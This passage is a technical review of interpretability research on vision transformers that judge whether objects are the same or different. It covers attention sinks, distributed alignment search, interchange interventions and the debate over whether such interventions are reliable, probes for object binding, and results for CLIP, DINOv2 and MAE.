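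Late attention to the background could also mean that the heads are doing very little. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend somewhere. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied tokens that draw attention from most of the image and found two kinds in pretrained ViTs. Some had value vectors close to zero, so a head attending to them output almost nothing. Others had values of normal size and broadcast much the same vector to every token. Both kinds produced similar attention maps. In the giant DINOv2 model, the near-zero kind was concentrated in early and middle layers and the broadcasting kind in deeper ones, which makes broadcasting the likelier explanation for late background attention.

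Yet even the broadcast may not carry a decision about whether the objects match. When Fesser and colleagues replaced the broadcast value with one from another image, the final patch representations changed much less than when they inserted the value of an ordinary token. The broadcast was apparently much the same for every image, whereas a "same" or "different" decision would have to vary between images. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, similarly describes these patches as acting like a fixed bias. Neither result comes from a model fine-tuned to compare objects, and fine-tuning could change what the broadcast carries.

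The register explanation is harder to defend for DINOv2. Lepori and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 might rely on registers more than the other models do in RMTS, because its background attention is high throughout. But Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in DINOv2 models of size Large and above. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports none in the base size, which Lepori and colleagues used in 2024. It also reports patches in DINOv2-Large that received heavy attention despite having ordinary norms, so a base-sized model might still store information in background patches without high norms.

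In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) deleted the five most active features of the highest-norm patches in DINOv2-Small. This changed the model's representations by 0.31 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for trained registers. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that models store information in background patches, because a model that small probably has no true high-norm tokens.

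Swapping background tokens between images would test this idea on the same–different task itself. Parodi and colleagues swapped register contents between images and found that performance stayed within about one percentage point of normal, so the registers' exact contents hardly mattered. An experimenter could run the fine-tuned CLIP on a "same" image and replace its background tokens after layer 6 with those from a "different" image. If the background tokens hold the decision, the model's answer should change to "different".

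## Testing whether shape and colour are represented separately

Attention patterns show that the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2 move information mostly within each object, but they don't show what those layers produce. To find out, Lepori and colleagues changed either an object's colour or its shape inside the network, leaving the other property alone. If a model stores the two properties separately and uses both, each change should alter its answer in a predictable way.

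### The algorithm under test

The predictions come from a causal model, a small program whose variables an experimenter can set by hand. For discrimination, the program extracts each object's shape and colour ($s_1$, $c_1$, $s_2$ and $c_2$), compares the shapes and the colours separately, and answers "same" only if both match.

Suppose an image shows a red circle and a blue circle. The program outputs "different", but setting $c_1$ to blue changes its output to "same". The test is whether some part of the ViT's internal vectors plays the role of $c_1$, so that overwriting that part with "blue" changes the ViT's output in the same way. The program for RMTS is slightly longer because it judges two pairs and then compares the judgments.

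### Swapping one property between two images

An interchange intervention runs the network on two images: a base image, whose answer should change, and a source image. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces part of the base image's vectors with the corresponding part from the source image, then runs the remaining layers as usual.

Take a base image with a red circle and a blue circle, and a source image with a blue star and a yellow star. The correct answer is "different" for both. The experimenter now copies something from the blue star into the red circle:

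| Copied from the blue star | What the later layers compare | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | red circle, blue circle | different |
| Colour only | blue circle, blue circle | same |
| Shape only | red star, blue circle | different |
| The whole object | blue star, blue circle | different |
| The answer for the source image | (the answer is already fixed) | different |

Lepori and colleagues used source images whose label matched the base image's, so that only a transfer of colour alone would flip the answer. If the source image's label were "same" and its object tokens already encoded that answer, copying the answer would be indistinguishable from copying the colour.

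The swap in the fourth row tests whether colour and shape are represented separately only if the source object has a different shape. If the source were a blue circle, copying the whole object would also produce "same". The written procedure specifies the source object's colour but not its shape, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the shapes in the image pairs.

Lepori and colleagues also ran swaps in the other direction, from "same" to "different". For example, the base image might show two red circles and the source image two blue stars. Copying a star's colour to one of the circles leaves a blue circle beside a red one, so the answer should become "different". This test is easier to pass, because copying the whole star or damaging the circle's vector would probably have the same effect. An intervention that always made the model answer "different" would succeed every time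 in this direction and never in the other, so it would score 50 per cent if the set is evenly split. An intervention that did nothing would score close to zero, because the target is always the opposite of the base image's label. Separate scores for the two directions would make a middling overall score easier to interpret.

### Distributed alignment search

To swap a colour, the experimenter has to know where the network represents it. Colour may be encoded as a direction across all 768 of a token's numbers, with none of them used only for colour. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such directions from examples.

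Let $h_b$ be the token of the base object and $h_s$ the token of the source object. The swap produces a new token

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_b + m\odot R\,h_s\big].$$

The rotation matrix $R$ expresses each token in new coordinates without stretching it, and $R^{\top}$ converts the result back. The mask $m$ has one entry per new coordinate. The new token takes its value from the source where the entry is 1 and from the base where the entry is 0. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

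In the original method, researchers chose the number of swapped coordinates by hand. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) learned this number during training in *Interpretability at Scale*, but the coordinates still had to be adjacent. Lepori and colleagues removed that restriction by learning a separate mask entry for each coordinate.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a switch that is either on or off, so during training each entry is a number between 0 and 1,

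$$m_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k/\tau}},$$

where training adjusts $\theta_k$ and the temperature $\tau$ falls on a fixed schedule. With $\theta_k = 0.1$, the entry is about 0.52 at a temperature of 1, but practically 1 at the final temperature of 0.005. For testing, the researchers round every entry to 0 or 1.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^{*}\mid h') + \lambda\sum_k m_k, \qquad \lambda = 0.001.$$

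Here $y^{*}$ is the program's answer after the same change, and $p(y^{*}\mid h')$ is the probability that the ViT assigns to it. The first term rewards swaps that have the predicted effect. The second is an $L_0$ sparsity penalty, which counts the selected coordinates and so discourages copying more of the token than necessary. The ViT's weights stay fixed.

Lepori and colleagues trained a separate rotation and mask for each property at each layer, using 2,000 image pairs for 20 epochs. They drew the training and test pairs from the corresponding splits of the ViT's data. Running DAS on every layer of one model took about 250 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 for fine-tuning. The resulting score, usually called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the ViT gives the answer the program predicts.

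### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a token has only two numbers, and that the network writes colour along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and shape along (−0.8, 0.6). Red has the value 5 and blue 10, while a circle has the value 5 and a star 10. A red circle is then

$$5\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 5\,(-0.8,\,0.6) = (-1,\,7).$$

| Token | As stored | After rotation (colour, shape) |
|---|---|---|
| Base: red circle | (−1, 7) | (5, 5) |
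| Source: blue star | (−2, 14) | (10, 10) |
| Swap of the first stored number | (−2, 7) | (4.4, 5.8) |
| Swap of the colour coordinate | (2, 11) | (10, 5) |

Swapping the first stored number gives a token that is neither red nor blue, and neither a circle nor a star. Swapping the second stored number also fails. But if the experimenter rotates both tokens, swaps the colour coordinate and rotates back, the result is (2, 11), the token for a blue circle. DAS has to find such a rotation in 768 dimensions instead of two.

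Geiger and colleagues show the same problem in a small network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true, which is also the last step of the discrimination program. The network answers correctly for all four inputs, but its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Copying the first hidden unit's value from the case (true, true) into the case (false, true) gives −0.26, which counts as false, although the program predicts true. Undoing the rotation before the swap gives 0.08, which counts as true. Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on a task with the same logic as RMTS, using lists of numbers instead of images. The network's accuracy could not show how it worked, but DAS found a rotation under which every swap had the predicted effect.

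### Whole objects and wrong objects

In models with 16-pixel patches, each object covers four tokens. Lepori and colleagues used the same rotation and mask for all four, and during training they shuffled the source object's patches before copying. For example, the top right patch of the base object might receive its colour or shape from the bottom left patch of the source object. With this shuffling, the swap can work reliably only if every token carries the property of the whole object. During testing, they copied each patch to its matching position.

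Shuffling makes the test much harder for shape than for colour. Any patch of a red object contains red pixels, so its token could carry the colour without information from the other patches. But each patch shows only about a quarter of the outline, so its token can represent the whole shape only after receiving information from the other three. The shape swaps still succeeded, which fits well with the within-object attention in the early layers.

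A control experiment copies from the wrong object in the source image. In the example above, the red circle would take its colour from the yellow star instead of the blue one. The resulting yellow circle still wouldn't match the blue circle, so the answer should stay "different". If every object token held the colours of both objects, the learned swap might copy "blue" from the yellow star's tokens as well, which would change the answer to "same".

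In CLIP, the control did no better than chance. Its expected score was above zero because it can legitimately succeed in one direction. When the source image shows two blue stars, either star supplies the right colour to turn a "same" image into a "different" one.

### Results by layer

In CLIP, swapping either shape or colour succeeds in the early layers, on both discrimination and RMTS. From layer 5 onwards, the swaps succeed no more often than chance, and sometimes less often. Results for DINOv2 are similar. The early layers of these two models therefore produce object representations in which one property can change without the other, and the later layers use these representations.

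Changing the first object's colour probably fails from layer 5 onwards because the second object's tokens already contain the original colour, and later layers no longer use the copy in the first object's tokens. The failure therefore doesn't show that the colour has disappeared from the first object's tokens. Changing it at this stage may even leave the network with two conflicting colours for the first object.

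The timing doesn't quite match the attention curves. In the discrimination model, attention between the objects peaks at layer 6, so if the whole comparison happened there, a swap at layer 5 should still affect it. Some of the information probably passes between the objects before the peak, since attention between them rises steadily through the earlier layers. The network may also store colour by layer 5 in a form that a rotation and a mask can't isolate.

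The models pretrained with DINO, ImageNet labels and MAE, and the model trained from scratch, separate shape and colour less clearly. An intermediate score does not establish partial separation, because even a wrong hypothesis can get one. Wu and colleagues tested four programs that the language model Alpaca might use to decide whether a price lies within a given range. Alpaca got 85 per cent of these questions right, and two of the programs scored at least that high in the swap test. The other two, which Wu and colleagues rejected, scored about 72 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for a random rotation tested on the same two programs.

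The test can also produce false successes when a model ignores one property. MAE's accuracy, for example, is consistent with comparing mostly colour. A model that does this might answer "same" for a red circle and a red star before any intervention. A shape swap meant to change the answer from "different" to "same" would then count as a success even though the answer was already "same". Using only base images that the model classifies correctly avoids this.

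The swaps also don't show whether the model compares colour and shape separately or judges only how alike the objects are overall. In the two-dimensional example, a red circle at (5, 5) and a blue circle at (10, 5) are 5 apart. The colour swap reduces that distance to zero, so a model that answered "same" at small distances would pass the test.

DAS could test whether the model compares colours and shapes separately by searching for the variable "the colours match". The base image might show a red circle and a blue circle, and the source image a green star and a green square. Both are labelled "different", because only the shapes match in the base image and only the colours match in the source image. Copying the variable's value from the source to the base should change the answer to "same", whereas copying only the colour green into the red circle would leave it at "different".

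### The 50 per cent plateau in RMTS

On RMTS, the success rate stays at around 50 per cent in the deeper layers. Lepori and colleagues caution that this could come from how they made the source images. They intervene on an object in one pair and take the new colour or shape from an object in the other pair. To make the source image, they edit that second object to give it the required property, which can change the image's correct answer.

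Suppose the base image has a red star and a blue star in one pair and two green squares in the other. The first pair is "different" and the second is "same", so the correct answer for the whole image is "different". To supply blue for the red star, the experimenter makes a source image by recolouring one of the green squares blue. Both pairs in the source image contain mismatched objects, so its correct answer is "same". Swapping in the blue should change the base image's answer to "same" too, because the two stars would then match. Copying the answer from the source image would therefore produce the same result as copying the colour.

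If the second pair had contained a green square and a yellow square, recolouring the yellow one would have left that pair mismatched and the source image's answer unchanged. Copying the answer would then give the wrong result. Over all the cases, the two effects balance:

| Pairs in the base image | Share of cases | How often copying the answer works |
|---|---|---|
| Both "same" | 25% | 100% |
| One "same", one "different" | 50% | 50% |
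| Both "different" | 25% | 0% |

The total is $0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 50$ per cent. Late layers could therefore produce the plateau by transferring the answer without transferring colour or shape. This doesn't undermine the early-layer results, because copying the answer can't raise the success rate above 50 per cent.

### Can a swap work through a pathway the model never uses?

Lepori and colleagues reuse the learned subspaces to insert features that no object had, and use the swap scores to predict how well models generalize, so much depends on whether DAS finds the right directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a subspace swap can have the predicted effect without touching the mechanism that the network normally uses. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

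$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, so it could affect the output but is always zero.

Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the third unit had been swapped, although the third unit never changed. Along this direction, the inputs differ only in the disconnected first unit, and the swap uses that difference to activate the dormant second unit.

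Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary". They used DAS to find two directions that encode which of the two names comes first, one in the hidden units of an MLP and one in the residual stream. They then measured how far swaps moved the model's preference from the correct name to the other. Zero means no change, and anything above 100 per cent means the preference reversed on average.

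| Location in layer 8 | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that isn't passed to later layers. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on its output. Results in the residual stream were consistent across all three versions. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem because everything that earlier layers write at a position passes through it, so nothing bypasses the swap.

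Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same diagnostic to the third unit of the small network, which everyone accepts as the real pathway. Part of that direction also has no direct effect on the output. Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 produces only 1.8, so the diagnostic would reject the real pathway too. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the labels in this small network are somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles.

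The two sides also disagree about the MLP result. The swap flipped GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one decision, so a single component that shifts the preference by almost half matters even if it rarely flips the answer. In practice, though, the disagreement is fairly narrow. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, DAS reached about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP.

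They also say that a fair use of DAS requires many training examples and separate examples for testing. Makelov and colleagues had trained some of their other directions on a single pair of facts. The 2024 ViT experiments meet both requirements, and they intervene on the residual stream because of this dispute. This makes a dormant pathway less likely but doesn't rule it out. Researchers could check further by identifying the heads that compare the objects and measuring how much of the learned colour subspace those heads can read. Makelov and colleagues did this for three heads in GPT-2, but nobody has yet identified the corresponding heads in the ViTs.

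### Vectors that no image would produce

A swap can also create a vector unlike any that the network produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with points in a circle of radius $r$ in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually has this effect for almost any region except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also observed the effect in practice with three common methods, including a version of DAS.

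Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. For example, if the later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, an unusually large positive value changes nothing. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an intervention produces the expected answer by activating a hidden unit that no natural input of that class activates. This intervention is not DAS, because it adds the average difference between two classes. In an extended version of the network, the altered state gives the expected answer in some contexts and the wrong one in others. An intervention could therefore succeed on the test images and still misrepresent how the network works.

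The ViT images reduce this risk because every colour occurs with every shape. If the network stores the two properties independently, its natural vectors form a grid, and swapping the colour moves an object from one point on the grid to another. In the two-dimensional example, the swapped token was identical to that of a blue circle. In a real network, position, pixel noise and interactions between colour and shape will make the match less exact.

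An experimenter can measure the mismatch directly by comparing the swapped vector with the average vector for the dataset's real blue circles at the same layer. Grant and colleagues use a similar distance to train DAS. In an experiment on a language model, they added it to the usual objective, which brought the swapped vectors closer to the natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic test with known features, they trained DAS on a version of the distance alone. This gave a gap between swapped and natural vectors of 0.007, against 0.032 under the usual objective, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. When they applied the learned rotations to classes left out of training, larger gaps were associated with lower accuracy and explained 73 per cent of its variation.

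Zhang (2026) used two simpler safeguards in *Seen but Unsaid*. Zhang edited vision-language models along directions that a probe had found, compared the effect with that of same-sized edits in 20 random subspaces, and checked that the lengths of the edited vectors stayed within their normal range. For colour swaps in a ViT, the equivalent of the random-subspace comparison would be to swap a random subspace with as many dimensions as the learned one.

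### Could DAS fit almost any algorithm?

DAS learns its rotation by optimising for successful swaps. If it could use any reversible transformation instead of a rotation, the swaps could succeed even for a false hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some such transformation matches the network to the algorithm. One assumption is that the hidden layers keep enough information to tell every input apart. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then compute the required result itself and convert it into a vector that makes the network give the right answer.

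The problem also appears in experiments. On the number version of RMTS, Sutter and colleagues reached more than 80 per cent success with a flexible transformation even when the network had random weights. With untrained Pythia language models, they reached 100 per cent on a sentence task.

Lepori and colleagues allow only a rotation and a mask, so the theorem doesn't apply to their result. Rotations also behaved differently from flexible transformations in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. In the Pythia model whose training they followed, success with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. In the number task, success with rotations fell in the third layer, whereas flexible transformations did well in every layer. If Lepori and colleagues' method could fit anything, its results in ViTs would not vary so much across layers and models. It works in CLIP's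 early layers but fails in its later ones, and it does less well in other pretrained models.

Rotations can still overfit. A rotation in 768 dimensions has $768 \times 767/2 = 294{,}528$ adjustable parameters, and Lepori and colleagues trained each rotation on 2,000 image pairs. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, rotations scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that even rotations may learn part of the task.

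Success on new images is therefore essential, but the 2024 test images use the same 16 colours and 16 shapes as the training images. A stricter test would be to learn the rotation on 12 of the colours and then try to swap the other four. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible transformation on sentences containing names it had not been trained on, its success rate was low. If a colour subspace also worked for the four held-out colours, it would be much harder to attribute to DAS's own training.

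Because DAS is restricted to rotations, a failed swap at layer 5 shows only that it found no usable linear subspace for colour there. A more flexible transformation might succeed, but such transformations can succeed even in an untrained network, so this would be weak evidence that the ViT still relied on the object's colour.

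## Checking how patches are grouped into objects

The 2024 images are aligned with the patches, so models hardly have to group patches into objects. In an ordinary photograph, a model has to work out which patches belong together before it can compare two objects.

A model must group features, as well as patches, into objects. Suppose a model has one code for colours and another for shapes, but no record of which colour goes with which shape. It would represent a red circle beside a blue square the same way as a blue circle beside a red square. It could still solve the discrimination task, because two objects are the same if and only if the image contains just one colour and one shape. But it would fail at RMTS. If one pair is two red circles and the other is two blue squares, turning one square red changes the answer but leaves the list of features as red, blue, circle and square. CLIP seems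 to tie colours to objects even in discrimination, since copying a colour from the wrong object did no better than chance.

Lepori and colleagues also tested their models on 1,024 rendered scenes of objects on a table, where the objects were not aligned with the image patches. The objects sit at varying distances, and some are partly hidden. Without further training, CLIP was right on 93.9 per cent of the scenes, while the other models scored between 48 and 53 per cent. But the scenes also have new objects, backgrounds and lighting, so the other models may have failed for reasons unrelated to grouping.

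Several newer studies measure whether a model represents which patches belong to the same object, but none of them tests whether it can judge two objects to be the same or different.

### Which colour goes with which shape

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much a model's vectors reveal about the combinations of features in an image. Each of their images used six colours and six shapes, which allow 36 combinations, and showed 18 of them. Let $O$ be the list of objects present and $Z$ the model's vectors. The binding information is

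$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O\mid Z),$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the list before looking at the vectors and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. On the test images, $H(O)$ was 39.9 bits. Knowing which colours and shapes were present would remove only 7.0 bits, leaving 32.9 bits of uncertainty about how they combined.

The researchers used probes to estimate the remaining uncertainty. They recovered 36.8 bits (92.2 per cent of the total) from the patch tokens in the last layer of DINOv2-Large and 19.4 bits (48.5 per cent) from the classification token. A model that compared objects using only its classification token could therefore confuse their features, although this test used 18 objects, far more than the two or four in the same–different tasks.

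Binding features in the patch tokens was easy here because the objects never overlapped. A token from inside a red circle can hold "red" and "circle" without interference from other objects. In rendered scenes, Huang and colleagues lowered the camera so that objects hid more of each other. The share of binding information they could recover, beyond what the features alone explained, fell from 58.7 to 45.0 per cent. These figures are for the classification token combined with the average of the patch tokens, so they aren't comparable with the 92.2 per cent.

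### Decoding whether two patches share an object

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li and colleagues studied the grouping of patches in photographs with labelled objects. They trained a probe to judge from two patch tokens, $x$ and $y$, whether the patches belong to the same object:

$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^{\top} W y + b).$$

Here $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix, $b$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The probe is quadratic because it multiplies entries of one token by entries of the other.

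A linear probe that scores each patch and adds the two scores cannot, in general, tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose patches of a car score $a$ and patches of a boat score $b$. Two car patches add up to $2a$, two boat patches to $2b$, and one of each to $a+b$, which is exactly halfway between. No cut-off can put both same-object pairs on one side and the mixed pair on the other. Multiplying the scores solves this problem. For example, if car patches score 1 and boat patches −1, the product is 1 for both same-object pairs and −1 for the mixed pair.

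The quadratic probe also beat probes that assign each patch to a class, such as "car", and then compare the classes. Li and colleagues infer that the model can tell apart objects of the same class. Their photographs give little evidence for this, because only 1.0 per cent of the patch pairs in a reconstruction of their test, made for *Objects as Addresses*, came from two objects of the same class. A perfect comparison of classes would get nearly all the other pairs right, so most of the class probes' errors must have had another cause, such as misclassified patches.

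Most patch pairs come from different objects, so always predicting "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. At its best layer, the quadratic probe reached an accuracy of 90.2 per cent for DINOv2-Large, 84.2 per cent for CLIP, 82.9 per cent for MAE and 76.3 per cent for a supervised ImageNet model. A simple threshold on the distance between the two patch vectors gave 77.16 per cent.

The paper is inconsistent about MAE. Its main table gives the 82.9 per cent above, but the appendix describes MAE as close to the baseline, with little or no object binding. That description would fit the supervised model's 76.3 per cent much better, so the labels may be wrong in either the table or the appendix.

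Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*. They placed two dots on a photograph and trained a small network to predict, from the two corresponding patch tokens, whether both dots lay on the same object. They call this a same/different judgment, but it concerns whether two points belong to one object. Both dots lay on one object in half of the 1,020 test trials, and the distances between dots were similar in both halves. MAE scored 80.7 per cent and two supervised ViTs scored 70.6 and 72.2 per cent, which supports the main table. DINOv2 scored 89.0 per cent, close to the human average of 90.

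### How identical objects merge

In DINOv2-Large, the same-object signal builds up through the middle layers, but later layers separate identical objects less well. Li and colleagues plotted the probe's scores for their picture of three red cars and a red boat. Early layers grouped similar surfaces, middle layers separated the individual objects, and late layers increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. In a simpler picture with two identical cars, the probe separated the cars before layer 12 of 24, but by the last layer it gave many pairs of patches from different cars a score near 1.

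The loss of position information may explain this. Attention produces identical outputs for two tokens with the same content and position vector, so only position can distinguish exact copies. When the researchers trained another probe to read each patch's coordinates, its error rose markedly at layer 21.

In a same–different task, a model is most likely to merge two objects into one when they match. Merging them after the comparison is harmless, but if the model merges them earlier, it might no longer represent two objects to compare.

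To test whether the same-object signal matters, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each token that the probe uses at layer 18 among the patches of the image. They then retrained simple classifiers to mark the regions in each photograph. The scores are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area.

| Share of patches shuffled | Regions by category | Individual objects |
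|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% |
| Half | 41.03% | 31.39% |
| All | 39.20% | 28.19% |

Shuffling lowered the score for individual objects by about a fifth and the score for categories by about a ninth, as one would expect if the signal helps separate individuals. But the probe may also pick up ordinary visual features, and shuffling those would lower the scores too. Shuffling a random subspace of the same size would help rule this out. The researchers caution that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

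### Smooth outlines as a grouping cue

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) investigated continuity, one cue that a model could use to group patches. The principle is that pieces forming a smooth outline probably belong to the same object. The researchers drew two identical blobs 5 to 12 pixels apart, so that colour and shape could not distinguish the blobs and closeness was an unreliable cue. They then trained the quadratic probe on these images.

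Two kinds of scrambled image served as controls. One rotated each blob patch in place, and the other shuffled the patches among the blob's positions. Both keep the content of the patches but break the outline. Across seven models, the best accuracy was between 90.4 and 99.0 per cent on intact blobs and between 81.3 and 87.3 per cent on scrambled ones, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. Continuity therefore seems to help, but other cues, such as closeness, must account for much of the accuracy. Some of the drop may also occur because the probe was not trained on scrambled blobs.

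To find the heads responsible, Tartaglini and Lepori slid one patch of a blob's border past its neighbours and recorded the strongest attention from the neighbours to that patch. They repeated this with the patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, which keeps its pixels but breaks the outline. The continuity index at displacement $t$ is

$$S(t) = \max\left(1,\ \frac{A_{\text{intact}}(t)}{A_{\text{rotated}}(t)}\right).$$

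As an invented example, if the neighbours' attention weight is 0.40 on the intact patch and 0.05 on the rotated one, the index is 0.40/0.05 = 8. In heads that track continuity, the index peaks at $t=0$, where the outline is unbroken, and declines as the patch moves away.

Most of these heads were in the first four layers, which fits the early peak in within-object attention that Lepori and colleagues found in CLIP. The same heads tended to be identified for blobs, open curves and photographed objects, with an average correlation of 0.664 between their scores.

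The researchers then replaced the output of each of the five highest-scoring heads before a given layer with that head's average output. In every model, they found a layer where this reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. In at least one layer per model, the effect was typically more selective than the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. But picking the most selective layer favours a positive result, and Tartaglini and Lepori call the evidence somewhat preliminary.

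### Telling apart two objects of the same kind

*Objects as Addresses* uses a stricter test, comparing pairs of patches from one object with pairs that span two objects of the same category in the same photograph. The pairs are also matched by offset, so if two patches of one zebra are three rows and one column apart, the comparison includes a pair with the same offset that spans two zebras. Without this matching, closeness alone would be a good predictor of whether two patches belong to the same object.

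The AUC of each measure is the probability that it gives a random same-object pair a higher score than a random different-object pair, so chance is .5. In eight pretrained models, the similarity of residual vectors gave an AUC of only .55 to .63. The best measure based on queries, keys or attention weights gave .62 to .81, and beat the similarity of values in every model. At the same heads, values were better at distinguishing categories. So where these heads attend depends on the individual object, while the information they carry is mostly about its category.

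The researchers summarise where a patch reads by its attention address, the average position it attends to:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}\, p_j.$$

Here $p_j$ is the row and column of patch $j$, and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the attention weight, rescaled so that the weights on image patches add up to 1. If a patch's rescaled weights are 0.6 on the patch at row 4, column 3 and 0.4 on the patch at row 4, column 8, its address is row 4, column 5.

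Patches of one object tend to share an address even when they look different. In photographs of several people, the address in one DINOv2 head distinguished two body parts of the same person from the same two parts of different people with an AUC of .935, compared with .651 for the residual vectors. The researchers also pasted identical copies of a zebra onto a background. Each copy had its own address. When they moved one copy, its address moved by 4.68 patches on average, and the other copy's address moved by 0.98.

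The researchers could also redirect the head's attention. Part of each key depends on the patch's position, and five numbers determine how a query responds to that part. They call these numbers the query's spatial request. In 215 photographs, they replaced the spatial request of a patch on person A with that of a patch on person B. The share of attention on B minus the share on A averaged −.50 before the edit and +.22 after it. Random edits of the same size left it at −.49.

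The edit changes where this head attends, but it doesn't make the network treat the patch as part of person B. Later heads attended slightly more to B after the edit, but they still attended more to A than to B.

### Whether individual identity fades

The two studies' results for late layers seem to conflict. In DINOv2-Large, identical cars merged towards the top of the network, whereas in the base-sized DINOv2, a head in layer 10 of 12 distinguished between identical zebras.

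The attention formula helps to reconcile them. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual vectors $h$, so, leaving out constant terms,

$$q_i^{\top}k_j = h_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K h_j.$$

This has the same form as the quadratic probe, but with a matrix that the network learned. If queries and keys separate two individuals, the residual vectors they come from must contain information that distinguishes them. The probe may have missed this information because its training photographs contained few pairs that required it.

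The merging is also real in one sense. In the same paper as the zebra test, grouping patches by their final DINOv2 features gave an agreement with the true objects of .289, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random grouping scores about 0. Grouping by spatial requests gave .615. The most likely explanation is that in late layers, the patch vectors of similar objects become more alike overall but keep a small part that identifies the individual object. A comparison in late layers could still use that part, though nobody in these studies checked whether one does.

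### Whether weak grouping explains MAE

MAE lacked the two stages in the 2024 attention patterns, and poor grouping would be an obvious explanation. The evidence mostly points the other way:

| Pretraining | Two stages in 2024 | Same-object probe | Two dots | Intact blobs | Attention AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Clear | 84.2% | – | 91.3% | .779 |
| DINOv2 | Less clean | 90.2% | 89.0% | 98.7% | .795 |
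| ImageNet | Loose | 76.3% | 70.6–72.2% | 95.5% | .648 |
| DINO | None | – | 76.5% | 91.2% | .627 |
| MAE | None | 82.9% | 80.7% | 99.0% | .812 |

The same-object probe column is for large models, and the other columns are for base-sized ones. The last column gives the AUC of attention weights in the offset-matched test. MAE scores highest in two of the four tests, while CLIP scores highest in none, although it has the clearest stages. Only the appendix remark about MAE's same-object probe suggests that MAE binds patches weakly. Even if it does, weak binding would poorly explain the 2024 result, because the aligned images required so little grouping.

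These comparisons are limited because the grouping scores come from models without same–different training, whereas Lepori and colleagues measured the stages after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may change how a model groups patches.

A model that groups patches well won't necessarily compare objects well either. DINOv2 nearly matched people on the two-dot test, but after fine-tuning on the plain shapes it classified only 48.0 per cent of the photorealistic same–different scenes correctly. Running the two-dot test on those scenes with the fine-tuned model would show whether it fails to separate the objects or separates them but fails to compare them.

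## Testing whether the comparison depends on the particular objects

Once a model has told two objects apart and encoded their shapes and colours, it still has to compare them. The comparison may depend on the particular objects to a greater or lesser degree, and three claims about it need separate evidence:

- The model has not memorized objects. It doesn't rely on a stored list of matches, such as "red circle with red circle".
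- The model can compare new values built from familiar features. For example, it can tell that two circles share a colour halfway between red and black, even though no training image contained that colour.
- The model can compare any two vectors. Whatever takes the place of the colour, identical contents count as "same" and different contents as "different".

A model that can compare new values might still be unable to compare some pairs of vectors.

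To test whether the comparison depends on the particular objects, Lepori and colleagues inserted new contents into the shape and colour subspaces. In RMTS, they also edited the model's intermediate judgment of whether a pair matches.

### Inserting colours and shapes that no object had

The insertion test reuses the subspaces that distributed alignment search (DAS) found for shape and colour. This time the experimenter overwrites the colour of both objects, because a new colour could never match an old one. Everything outside the colour subspace stays the same.

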